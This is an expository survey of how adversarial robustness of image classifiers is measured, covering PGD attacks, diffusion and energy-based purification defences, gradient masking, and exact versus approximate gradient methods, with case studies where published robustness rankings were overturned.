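# Exact and approximate gradients in adaptive attacks, and whether robustness rankings of defences can be trusted

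## How robustness scores and rankings are produced

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. People usually don't notice the change. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) reports that a standard attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 95.30% on ordinary test pictures to zero.

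Researchers compare defences by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the defended classifier still labels correctly after an evaluator has attacked each one. (The share on unaltered pictures is called standard, natural or clean accuracy.) Published tables rank defences by robust accuracy, and readers take a higher rank to mean a safer defence. How far they can trust the ranking depends on the attack used to produce the scores. The attack has been a particular problem when evaluating defences that clean a picture through many random steps before classifying it.

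### Threat models

Robust accuracy has no meaning without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may change the input. Most results in this field concern CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The usual limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means no value may change by more than 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, evaluators often use 4/255. Another common limit for CIFAR-10 uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, and is typically 0.5 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so a score under one limit is a poor guide to the score under the other.

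Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the system's internals, a grey-box attacker knows part of them, and a white-box attacker knows all of them, including the architecture and trained weights of both the classifier and the defence. Evaluators prefer white-box access because it is the hardest case for the defender.

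The designer of an adaptive attack builds it with full knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Access alone does not make an attack a good test, since an attacker who knows every detail of a defence can still run an off-the-shelf method that ignores it.

### Why a score is only an upper bound

A user of a defence wants to know the share of pictures for which no permitted change causes an error. Nobody can find this by trying every change, because under the 8/255 limit each of the 3,072 values in a small picture can take up to 17 levels, which gives roughly 10^3780 permitted versions. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, call exact evaluation of this worst case infeasible. An attack searches a tiny, well-chosen part of the permitted versions.

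The search has lopsided results. If it turns up a permitted change that causes an error, the matter is settled for that picture, and no later argument can restore it. If it turns up nothing, either the picture is safe or the search was poor, and the score counts the picture as correct in both cases. In symbols, write $B(x)$ for the set of permitted versions of picture $x$, $c(x)$ for the label the defended classifier gives it, $y$ for the right label, and $A(x)$ for the version that attack $A$ returns. Then over $n$ test pictures

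$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x'\in B(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[c(x')=y_i]\;\;\le\;\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c(A(x_i))=y_i].$$

The left side is the true robustness on those pictures and the right side is the published score. A random defence needs a rule for combining its many outputs into one label $c(x)$ before the inequality makes sense. A weaker attack can only leave the published score too high, so it can make a defence look more robust than it is. The people who propose a defence usually run the first attack on it, so a weak attack can go unnoticed until somebody else tries.

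The same defence can score very differently under different attacks. Hill and colleagues (2020) tested one defence twice, with the same trained networks and the same 8/255 limit. Its robust accuracy was 78.91% against adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, and 54.90% against an adaptive attack. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) retrained a smoother version of the same design. It scored 49.80% under the kind of adaptive attack used in the 2020 paper, and 6.08% when the attack followed the exact gradient of the whole defence. The 6.08% figure is still an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy.

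Certification methods can give a lower bound on robustness by proving that no change below some size alters the label. But Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that, for diffusion-based defences, such guarantees cover only small ℓ2 changes and need thousands of random samples per picture. In practice, nearly all rankings are based on attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less weight to the right label. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry tells how fast the loss rises as that value rises. PGD takes many small steps uphill and after each one pulls the picture back inside the permitted limit:

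$$x_{j+1}=\Pi\big(x_j+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_j),y)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi$ the projection. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each value to the permitted interval around the original. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero. Because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, the loss rises most, to a first-order approximation, when every value moves by the full step in whichever direction increases the loss.

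An example picture has two pixels with original values (120, 40). The attack can change each pixel by at most 8 levels and uses a step size of 2. After some steps it has reached (127, 36), where the gradient is (0.1, −0.5) per level.

1. The signs are (+1, −1), so the step is (+2, −2) and leads to (129, 34).
2. The permitted interval is 112 to 128 for the first pixel and 32 to 48 for the second.
3. The projection pulls 129 back to 128 and leaves 34 alone. The new point is (128, 34).

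The first pixel has moved by 1 level and the second by 2, so the gradient predicts a rise in the loss of 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1.

Suppose the attacker has only a rough estimate of the gradient, (−0.1, −0.9). The second entry is badly off in size, but this has no effect because the sign step ignores size. The first entry is off by less but has the wrong sign, so the attack moves that pixel down to 125 and the loss rises by only 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. An estimate with wrong signs at many of the 3,072 values can make the attack fail, and the evaluator then records a high robust accuracy.

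### Purification

The best-known way to defend a classifier is adversarial training, which trains it on adversarial examples. A purification defence instead passes each input through a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes before classification. Purification is attractive because a purifier can be added to an existing classifier without retraining it and does not depend on guessing the type of attack beforehand.

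*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, the defence that most later work uses for comparison. Its purification process has two stages and relies on a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to remove noise from pictures a little at a time.

First, DiffPure shrinks the input $x_a$ slightly and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

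$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $t^*$ sets the amount of noise, from 0 for none to 1 for noise alone. (Here $\alpha$ is the noise schedule, not PGD's step size.) On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used $t^*=0.1$. With a typical schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the models' pixel scale of −1 to 1. The 8/255 limit lets an attacker change each pixel value by at most 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

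Second, the diffusion model goes from $t^*$ back to 0, removing some noise and adding a little fresh noise at each step. Nie and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, which gives 100 steps. The classifier then labels the result.

The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise. Nie and colleagues proved that more noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked pictures steadily more alike, but enough noise also erases what the picture shows. Raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered their standard accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy, under one of their attacks, from 77.43% to 81.40%.

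The purifier of Hill and colleagues works differently. They trained an energy-based model, a network $U$ that assigns low values ("energies") to realistic pictures and high values to unrealistic ones. Starting from the attacked picture, the defence repeats a Langevin update, a small move downhill in energy plus a random nudge:

$$X_{k+1}=X_k-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k)+\tau Z_k,$$

where $\tau$ is the step size and $Z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. It takes a long run to forget the attacker's changes. Up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness in their tests, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000. They settled on 1,500, at a price in ordinary performance: standard accuracy fell from 95.30% to 84.12%.

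Four other purifiers recur in the literature on evaluation:

- **GDMP**, from Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, adds and removes noise several times over, and can steer each denoising pass so that the result stays close to the input. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), the original test against PGD used four rounds of 36 noising and 36 denoising steps.
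- **ADP**, the method of Yoon and colleagues, adds one dose of noise at the start and then takes a few denoising steps with no further randomness. It averages the classifier's output over several such runs.
- **The DDPM purifier**, from Blau, Kawar and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*, is close to DiffPure but uses a diffusion model that works in discrete steps (a denoising diffusion probabilistic model, hence the name). Blau and colleagues took every tenth step from a depth of 140; Du and colleagues later ran a version with 100 steps.
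- **MimicDiffusion**, from Song and Lai (2023), in *MimicDiffusion*, starts from pure noise and generates a new picture, using the attacked one only as a guide during the middle part of the process. It measures closeness to the guide by summed absolute differences, because the gradient of that distance often comes out the same for the attacked picture as for the clean one.

Blau and colleagues give the usual intuition for why purification should work, which is that the injected noise is much larger than the attacker's changes and masks them. Kassis and colleagues object that this treats the purifier as a fixed filter. The purifier is a neural network, and an attacker who can follow its gradient can look for changes that push it towards images the classifier will mislabel. Testing a purifier's robustness therefore requires attacking the purifier and classifier together.

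### Attacking through a random purifier

Randomness is the first difficulty. The same input takes a different path through the purifier on every run, so each run has a different gradient, and a change that fools the classifier on one run may fail on the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker purifies the current picture $H$ times, averages the classifier's outputs, and follows the gradient of the loss at that average:

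$$\bar f(x)=\frac{f(\hat x_1)+\dots+f(\hat x_H)}{H},\qquad \text{gradient}=\nabla_x L\big(\bar f(x),y\big),$$

where $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_H$ are the results of the $H$ independent runs. If three runs contribute +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3 for some pixel, the average is +0.2 and PGD moves the pixel up. An attacker who had drawn only the second run would have moved it down. Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Du and colleagues all used 20 runs in their main experiments.

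Memory is the harder problem. To get the gradient with respect to the original pixels, the attacker has to apply the chain rule backwards through every purification step. The derivative of each step depends on that step's inputs, so ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of the forward pass. For example, squaring 3 and then squaring the result gives 9 and then 81. The derivative of the whole calculation is (2 × 9) × (2 × 3) = 108, which uses both the 3 and the 9, so both must be kept. In a purifier, the attacker must store a whole image for each step, along with everything the network computed within that step.

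The memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. Du and colleagues found that, for an energy-based purifier working on a single CIFAR-10 image, ordinary backpropagation no longer fitted in GPU memory past 150 steps, whereas the defence uses 1,500. Lee and Kim also describe the memory needed for diffusion purifiers as often impractical.

These attacks are also slow, though still feasible. An attack of 100 PGD steps, with 20 runs per step, against a defence that uses 1,500 Langevin steps requires three million passes through the energy model for one image, not counting gradient computation. This is why robust accuracies for purifiers usually come from a few hundred images rather than the full test set of 10,000. Nie and colleagues used 512, and Du and colleagues used 510.

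For years evaluators avoided the memory problem by not computing the full gradient. Nie and colleagues complained in 2022 that earlier work on purification had used either black-box attacks or approximate gradients, and that this made the defences hard to compare with adversarially trained ones.

### What a ranking is supposed to tell

Their own paper contains a typical ranking. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, DiffPure came first with a robust accuracy of 81.40%, ADP second with 70.01%, and the energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues third with 54.90%. All three figures come from an attack that ran the real purifier in the forward pass but computed the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. In other papers, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 90.1% for GDMP under a PGD attack, and Song and Lai reported an average of 92.67% for MimicDiffusion.

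Each of these numbers is an upper bound on a defence's true robustness, which is the share of pictures it would still label correctly against the strongest attacker that the threat model permits. Readers want defences ranked by true robustness, but the gap between the bound and the true value can differ from one defence to the next. Ranking by the bounds gives the right order only if those gaps are about equal, or small next to the differences between scores in the table.

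## How gradient masking makes a defence look strong

Published scores overstate robustness most when there is gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist within the permitted limit but the defence's gradients are useless for finding them. Masking inflates some scores much more than others, so a weak defence can rank above a stronger one.

Most later work on gradient masking starts from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which uses "obfuscated gradients" to mean masking caused by the defence's design. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training.

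### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative or because rounding errors distort the calculation. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold that the value exceeds. With ten thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The value 0.69 and those immediately around it have the same code, so the gradient there is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise 0.69 to 0.721, which would change the classifier's input for that pixel to 1111111000.

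Stochastic gradients come from random defences, and EOT overcomes them only if it averages enough runs. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 on half the runs and −2 on the other half, so the true average is +0.5. Averaging 25 runs gives the right sign about 79% of the time, and averaging 100 runs gives it about 97% of the time.

Exploding and vanishing gradients arise when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If every step shrinks a change by 10%, then 100 steps leave a factor of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. PGD can still use a gradient that small because it uses only the sign. Hill and colleagues' purifier runs for 1,500 steps, which would make the factor about 10^−69. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, which has no sign. If every step enlarged the change by 10% instead,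 the factor would be about 10^62, which is too large for single precision to represent.

### Nine defences from 2018

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, all within the original papers' threat models. The table gives the accuracy of each of the seven defences under attack, without any added adversarial training. A dash means that Athalye and colleagues quote no comparable original figure.

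| Defence | How it works | Kind of obfuscation | Data | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns pixel values into codes | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | shattered | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | shattered | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
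| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random parts of the network | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | rescales the picture and adds a border | stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the picture towards a more probable one | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | swaps the picture for a similar generated one | vanishing or exploding | MNIST (handwritten digits) | over 95% | 55% |

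The local intrinsic dimensionality paper presented its method as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. The remaining two of the nine were adversarial training and a variant called cascade adversarial training. Both held up under attack, with adversarial training keeping 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and the cascade variant keeping 15% at about half that limit.

The original tests failed for fairly ordinary reasons. The test of activation pruning used a single gradient step computed from a single random run, and averaging ten runs per step was enough to break the defence. The test of random resizing covered only a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and the defence's designers dismissed anything larger as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend, like Defense-GAN, is a purification defence. Its designers ruled out attacking the whole system because the gradient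 would vanish over so many steps and require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues got round this with BPDA, which runs the real defence forwards but uses a simple stand-in when computing the gradient.

The case study also includes an early example of a ranking being reversed. In its designers' tests, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 80%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Under the new attack, the combination scored 30%. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the designers had trained it against their own weak attack.

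### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspicious.

1. **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can do everything that a single large step can do and then go on improving. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker is free to ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack. If using the gradient makes the result worse, the gradient is misleading.
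3. **An attack with no limit on the changes fails on some pictures.** Such an attacker could replace a cat with a truck, so every classifier must fail.
4. **Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** Trying 100,000 random points near a picture is a very crude search in 3,072 dimensions, and an attack with useful directions should do better.
5. **A larger limit doesn't help the attacker.** Every change allowed under 8/255 is also allowed under 16/255, and many more besides, so accuracy should fall noticeably.

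*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a training method called Adversarial Interpolation on CIFAR-10 and found several signs of gradient masking. PGD left 73.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 70.0% at 16/255, so doubling the limit lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. With no limit, the network still labelled 4% of the pictures correctly. A black-box attack did slightly better than PGD, leaving 73.0% accuracy instead of 73.5%. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of three gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack, reduced accuracy to 39%.

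The signs of gradient masking are easy to check for, and designers still cite their absence as evidence for a defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that attacks on its defence grow stronger with more iterations and larger perturbation limits, and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, as evidence that the defence doesn't rely on gradient obfuscation.

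### A defence that passed the checklist

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inference is unsafe, using Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's internal values or weights and learns during training how much noise to use. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation.

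Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, a common type of image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. At a limit of 4/255, a ten-step PGD attack left the ordinary network with 50.94% accuracy and one noisy version with 60.60%, so the noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points. When the attacker used EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 runs, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, more than six points below the ordinary one. All 16 noisy networks they tested, including some with a second architecture or a smaller limit, were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts under plain PGD and less accurate under EOT.

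Such a defence can pass the checklist because the checklist compares attacks with one another and misses anything that weakens them all. Noise weakens both single-step and iterative attacks, so the iterative attack remains stronger. Against the noisy network above, a single step left 71.24% accuracy and ten steps left 60.60%, which is the order expected without gradient masking.

Popovic and colleagues took the clean checklist result from the original paper and did not repeat all five tests on their own ImageNet networks, which weakens their counterexample somewhat. The main conclusion still holds, and Athalye and colleagues had warned that their signs might not cover every case. An evaluator who sees one of the signs has good reason to distrust the attack and should improve it, but finding none rules out only some ways the attack could fail, and the evaluator learns little about the rest.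 Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, though they say that even this may miss some masked defences.

### Measuring masking directly

Several researchers have treated masking as a matter of degree and tried to measure it. Gomes compared five measures and preferred two based on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. One compares the change made by a single gradient step with the total change made by a ten-step PGD attack. The other compares successive iterations of PGD. A low value of either measure means that the gradient at the starting picture is a poor guide to where the loss is high.

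A network trained on PGD examples scored 0.72 on the single-step comparison, while one trained on single-step examples at 16/255 scored 0.07. The second network was badly masked, with 77% accuracy against a single step of 8/255 and 0% against PGD. Adversarial Interpolation scored 0.45, and nine other published defences that showed no signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77. But an ordinary undefended network scored 0.06, so a low score doesn't by itself distinguish a masked network from a merely fragile one. Gomes also notes that the scores depend on the network's architecture and that the measures are based on intuition and experiment, without much theory.

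Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It estimates how much more loss an attack could still gain from the point $x^k$ it has reached:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x \ell(x^k)\big\rangle.$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes to the original picture $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Take the two-pixel picture from the PGD example, with original values (120, 40) and a limit of 8 levels. The attack has reached (128, 34), and suppose the gradient there is still (0.1, −0.5). The first pixel cannot rise any further. The second can fall by another 2 levels, for a gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the FOSC is 1. At (128, 32) it would be 0. A high value at the end of an attack means the attack has not converged.

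Li and colleagues applied this to TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different outputs on clean and attacked versions of a picture. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and found that masking could arise by chance. Two runs differed only in their random seed:

| Run | Ten-step PGD | Black-box part of AutoAttack | Full AutoAttack |
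|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

An evaluator who relied on ten-step PGD would have ranked the masked network first, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was half that of the other network. Masking occurred in seven of ten runs with these settings. It occurred in all ten when Li and colleagues halved the batch size (the number of images per training step) and in none when they doubled it. When masking set in during training, accuracy under PGD barely moved, but the FOSC jumped, and a measure of how well the gradient signs agree from one attack step to another also changed sharply.

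The FOSC fails when the gradient is exactly zero, as with thermometer encoding, because the FOSC is then zero too and the attack looks perfectly converged. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) therefore combine six automatic indicators. One fires when the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it. Another draws 100 points extremely close to the picture and fires if the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average, which suggests a random or jagged loss. A third runs an attack with no limit and fires if it doesn't succeed. The other three check for faults in how the evaluator ran the attack, such as stopping too early. Pintor and colleagues compare the method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

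### The fall of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Defences with masked gradients still appeared after 2018. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed one in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It makes several noisy copies of the input at different resolutions, collects predictions from many layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the layers' scores and then takes the third-highest score across layers for each class, so that no single layer can decide the answer.

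The evidence for the defence looked unusually good. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class, recognisable features of that class appeared. This suggested that the gradients were informative, because many truly robust networks behave the same way. The defence had also done well against AutoAttack.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defence from the public code and plotted the loss around a test picture. The loss surface was full of spikes, and it became much smoother when they fixed the defence's random choices, so randomness was causing a large part of the spikiness. They also rebuilt the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation should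 then have succeeded every time, but it succeeded on only 60% of the pictures.

CrossMax was another source of masking. Attacks worked well on a copy of the defence that took a simple average over the layers. This left open whether CrossMax made the network robust or only hid the route to its errors. Zhang and colleagues settled the matter by taking the adversarial examples they had made on the copy and showing them to the real defence, which many of them fooled. Their attack grew in stages, all at a limit of 8/255:

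| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, using gradients from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding further runs and steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result, including a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

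These figures come from only 100 test images, so they are uncertain by several percentage points, but the drop on CIFAR-10 is about 50 points. None of the techniques was new. Recognisable gradients and a good score against a standard package of attacks both turned out to be poor evidence of robustness.

An early version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the result to a coding error that let changes to the images grow as large as 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures above come from their corrected version. In Fort's preliminary test of a stronger model, with the limit properly enforced, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20%. He also objects that some successful attacks change what the picture actually shows. A lecture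 audience, shown attacked pictures of a house and the sea with a short list of classes to choose from, mostly saw a road and a mountain, as the model did. Two pictures are too few to tell how much of the lost accuracy this could explain.

### A purifier that may be hard to attack for other reasons

A defence that keeps some accuracy after a serious attempt to break it is harder to interpret than one that collapses. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied purifiers that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, which removes fine detail and perhaps the attacker's changes too. Some compression models aim to stay close to the original, while others aim for realism and fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. Räber and colleagues found that realistic models were harder to attack, and attribute this to the realism itself rather than to masking.

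One model, Hyperprior, which doesn't aim for realism, did show gradient masking. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 78.84% accuracy when PGD used its true gradient. Replacing part of that gradient with random numbers made hardly any difference, so that part had not been helping PGD. When the attacker trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used its gradient instead, Hyperprior's accuracy fell to 0.98%.

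The main evidence for realism comes from CRDR, a compression model whose level of realism can be adjusted. Räber and colleagues attacked it using black-box examples, its true gradient, two stand-in gradients, changes meant to distort the reconstruction, and gradients taken at other realism settings. They also varied the perturbation limit and the number of steps. The true-gradient attack was usually the strongest or close to it. With a limit of 16/255, 400 steps of PGD left only 1.30% accuracy in the realistic setting, so the attack could break the defence when the limit was large enough. Raising the realism also did not make the loss surface more jagged.

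The number of steps made a large difference:

| PGD steps at 4/255 | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Most of the study's other results use ten steps, which makes CRDR look nearly twice as robust as it is under the longer attack. With more steps, the advantage of realism shrinks from about 20 points to under 12, but remains. The longer attack also weakens one piece of evidence for masking. At 16/255, 100 steps with the true gradient left 2.54% accuracy, compared with 7.98% for 100 steps with the imitation network's gradient. Räber and colleagues had compared that 7.98% with the 13.93% left by only ten steps with the true gradient, and read the difference as a sign of some masking.

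Some masking remains, and Räber and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking". Attacks using gradients from a less realistic setting worked slightly better than those using the true gradients, lowering accuracy at 8/255 to 21.18% rather than 23.92%. At both levels of realism, the loss surface was about six times as uneven as that of the bare classifier. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that realism makes these models harder to attack without adding to the masking already there. Räber and colleagues did not test compression models that use diffusion, or repeat their experiments with different random seeds.

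They made a small attempt to attack Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier with a stand-in gradient from an imitation network, but it failed. Accuracy was 69% on 100 pictures, against 68% with no attack. Räber and colleagues then cut the purifier to nine diffusion steps so that the exact gradient fitted in memory, and ran PGD with EOT at the same limit of 8/255. The system had labelled all 64 pictures correctly beforehand, but it got an average of only 28.1% right in the second half of the attack. The shortened purifier was a weaker defence, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they clearly contrast with the results for Hyperprior, where the exact gradient was useless and the stand-in broke the defence.

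## Choosing between exact and approximate gradients

No single gradient method suits every defence. Evaluators have five main options, ordered roughly from least to most faithful to the purifier: BPDA, the adjoint method, the surrogate process, the segment-wise method used in the attack DiffAttack, and checkpointing, which gives the exact gradient.

### The chain rule through a purifier

All five start from the same equation. Suppose the noised picture $x_T$ enters a purifier of $T$ steps, and each step turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$ with the help of fresh noise $\epsilon_t$:

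$$x_{t-1}=D_t(x_t,\epsilon_t),\qquad t=T,\dots,1.$$

The classifier sees only the final picture, $x_0$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_t$. Ordinary backpropagation through the classifier gives $g_0$, and the chain rule carries it back through the purifier one step at a time:

$$g_t=J_t^{\top}g_{t-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_T=J_T^{\top}\cdots J_2^{\top}J_1^{\top}g_0.$$

Here $J_t$ is the step's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output pixel changes with each input pixel. DiffPure first scales down the image's pixel values, which also multiplies the gradient by about 0.95 but doesn't change its signs.

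A purifier with two pixels and a single linear step shows what is at stake. Its outputs are

$$z_1=0.1x_1,\qquad z_2=0.9x_1+0.5x_2,$$

and the loss gradient at the output is (1, −0.5). The attacker would like to raise $z_1$ and lower $z_2$, but controls only $x_1$ and $x_2$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $x_1$ is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35, and for $x_2$ it is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25.

An attacker who ignores the purifier uses (1, −0.5) as the input gradient. This approximate gradient has the opposite sign to the exact one for $x_1$. Raising $x_1$ increases $z_2$ nine times as much as $z_1$, so the loss falls overall. With a sign step of 0.1, following the exact gradient lowers both pixels and raises the loss by 0.035 + 0.025 = 0.06. Following the approximate gradient raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, which changes the loss by −0.035 + 0.025 = −0.01.

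If the purifier applied the same step twice, the chain rule would multiply the gradient by the Jacobian again, changing it from (−0.35, −0.25) to (−0.26, −0.125). DiffPure applies 100 steps on CIFAR-10, each with a different Jacobian.

### BPDA

On the backward pass, BPDA usually replaces the purifier with the identity function, which amounts to setting every $J_t$ to the identity matrix. The attacker purifies the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified picture, and applies it to the original pixels. The second attacker in the example did this.

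Athalye and colleagues designed the identity version for preprocessors that return something close to their input and have no usable derivative. They note that the ordinary gradient through the whole system is often enough if the preprocessor is smooth. They also found that an attack can still succeed over many steps with slightly wrong gradients, though it often needs more steps than it would with exact ones. The replacement for the preprocessor has to be used only in the backward pass. When they used it in the forward pass as well, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

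The weak point is inferring similar slopes from similar values. The function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ is never more than 0.01 away from $x$, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. For an attacker who takes steps much longer than the ripples, the identity is the better guide, because its slope matches the function's overall rise. In the linear example, the exact gradient is the better guide, because the purifier moves information from one pixel to another and the identity leaves that out.

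Diffusion purifiers seem to behave like the linear example. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) compared several attacks on DiffPure at 8/255. Two black-box attacks left DiffPure with 83.37% and 82.81% accuracy, and BPDA left it with 78.13%. With full access to the defence, BPDA lowered accuracy by less than five points more than the better black-box attack.

BPDA is cheap, at least. It needs no backward pass through the purifier, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

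### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues wanted to follow the purifier's derivatives without storing every step. They treated purification as a continuous process, which the program only approximates with its 100 steps. Leaving out the noise for a moment, such a process obeys an equation of the form $dx/ds=F(x,s)$, where $s$ runs from the noisy picture to the clean one. The gradient $a(s)$ of the loss with respect to $x(s)$ then obeys an equation of its own:

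$$\frac{da}{ds}=-\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top}a.$$

Because DiffPure's noise is additive, the same equation holds along any single noise path. The attacker starts at the purified picture with $a=g_0$ and solves backwards for the picture and the gradient together, replaying the same noise. The solver recovers each earlier picture as it goes, so memory use stays constant.

Nie and colleagues say the result is the full gradient if the solver's numerical error is small. A one-variable example, $dx/ds=x^2$ with a step of 0.1, shows where the error comes from. Starting from 1, the forward step gives 1 + 0.1 × 1² = 1.1. Solving backwards from 1.1 gives 1.1 − 0.1 × 1.1² = 0.979, not 1. The derivative of the forward step is 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 1.2, but the backward solver evaluates it at 1.1 and gets 1.22. These errors can build up over 100 steps through a large neural network.

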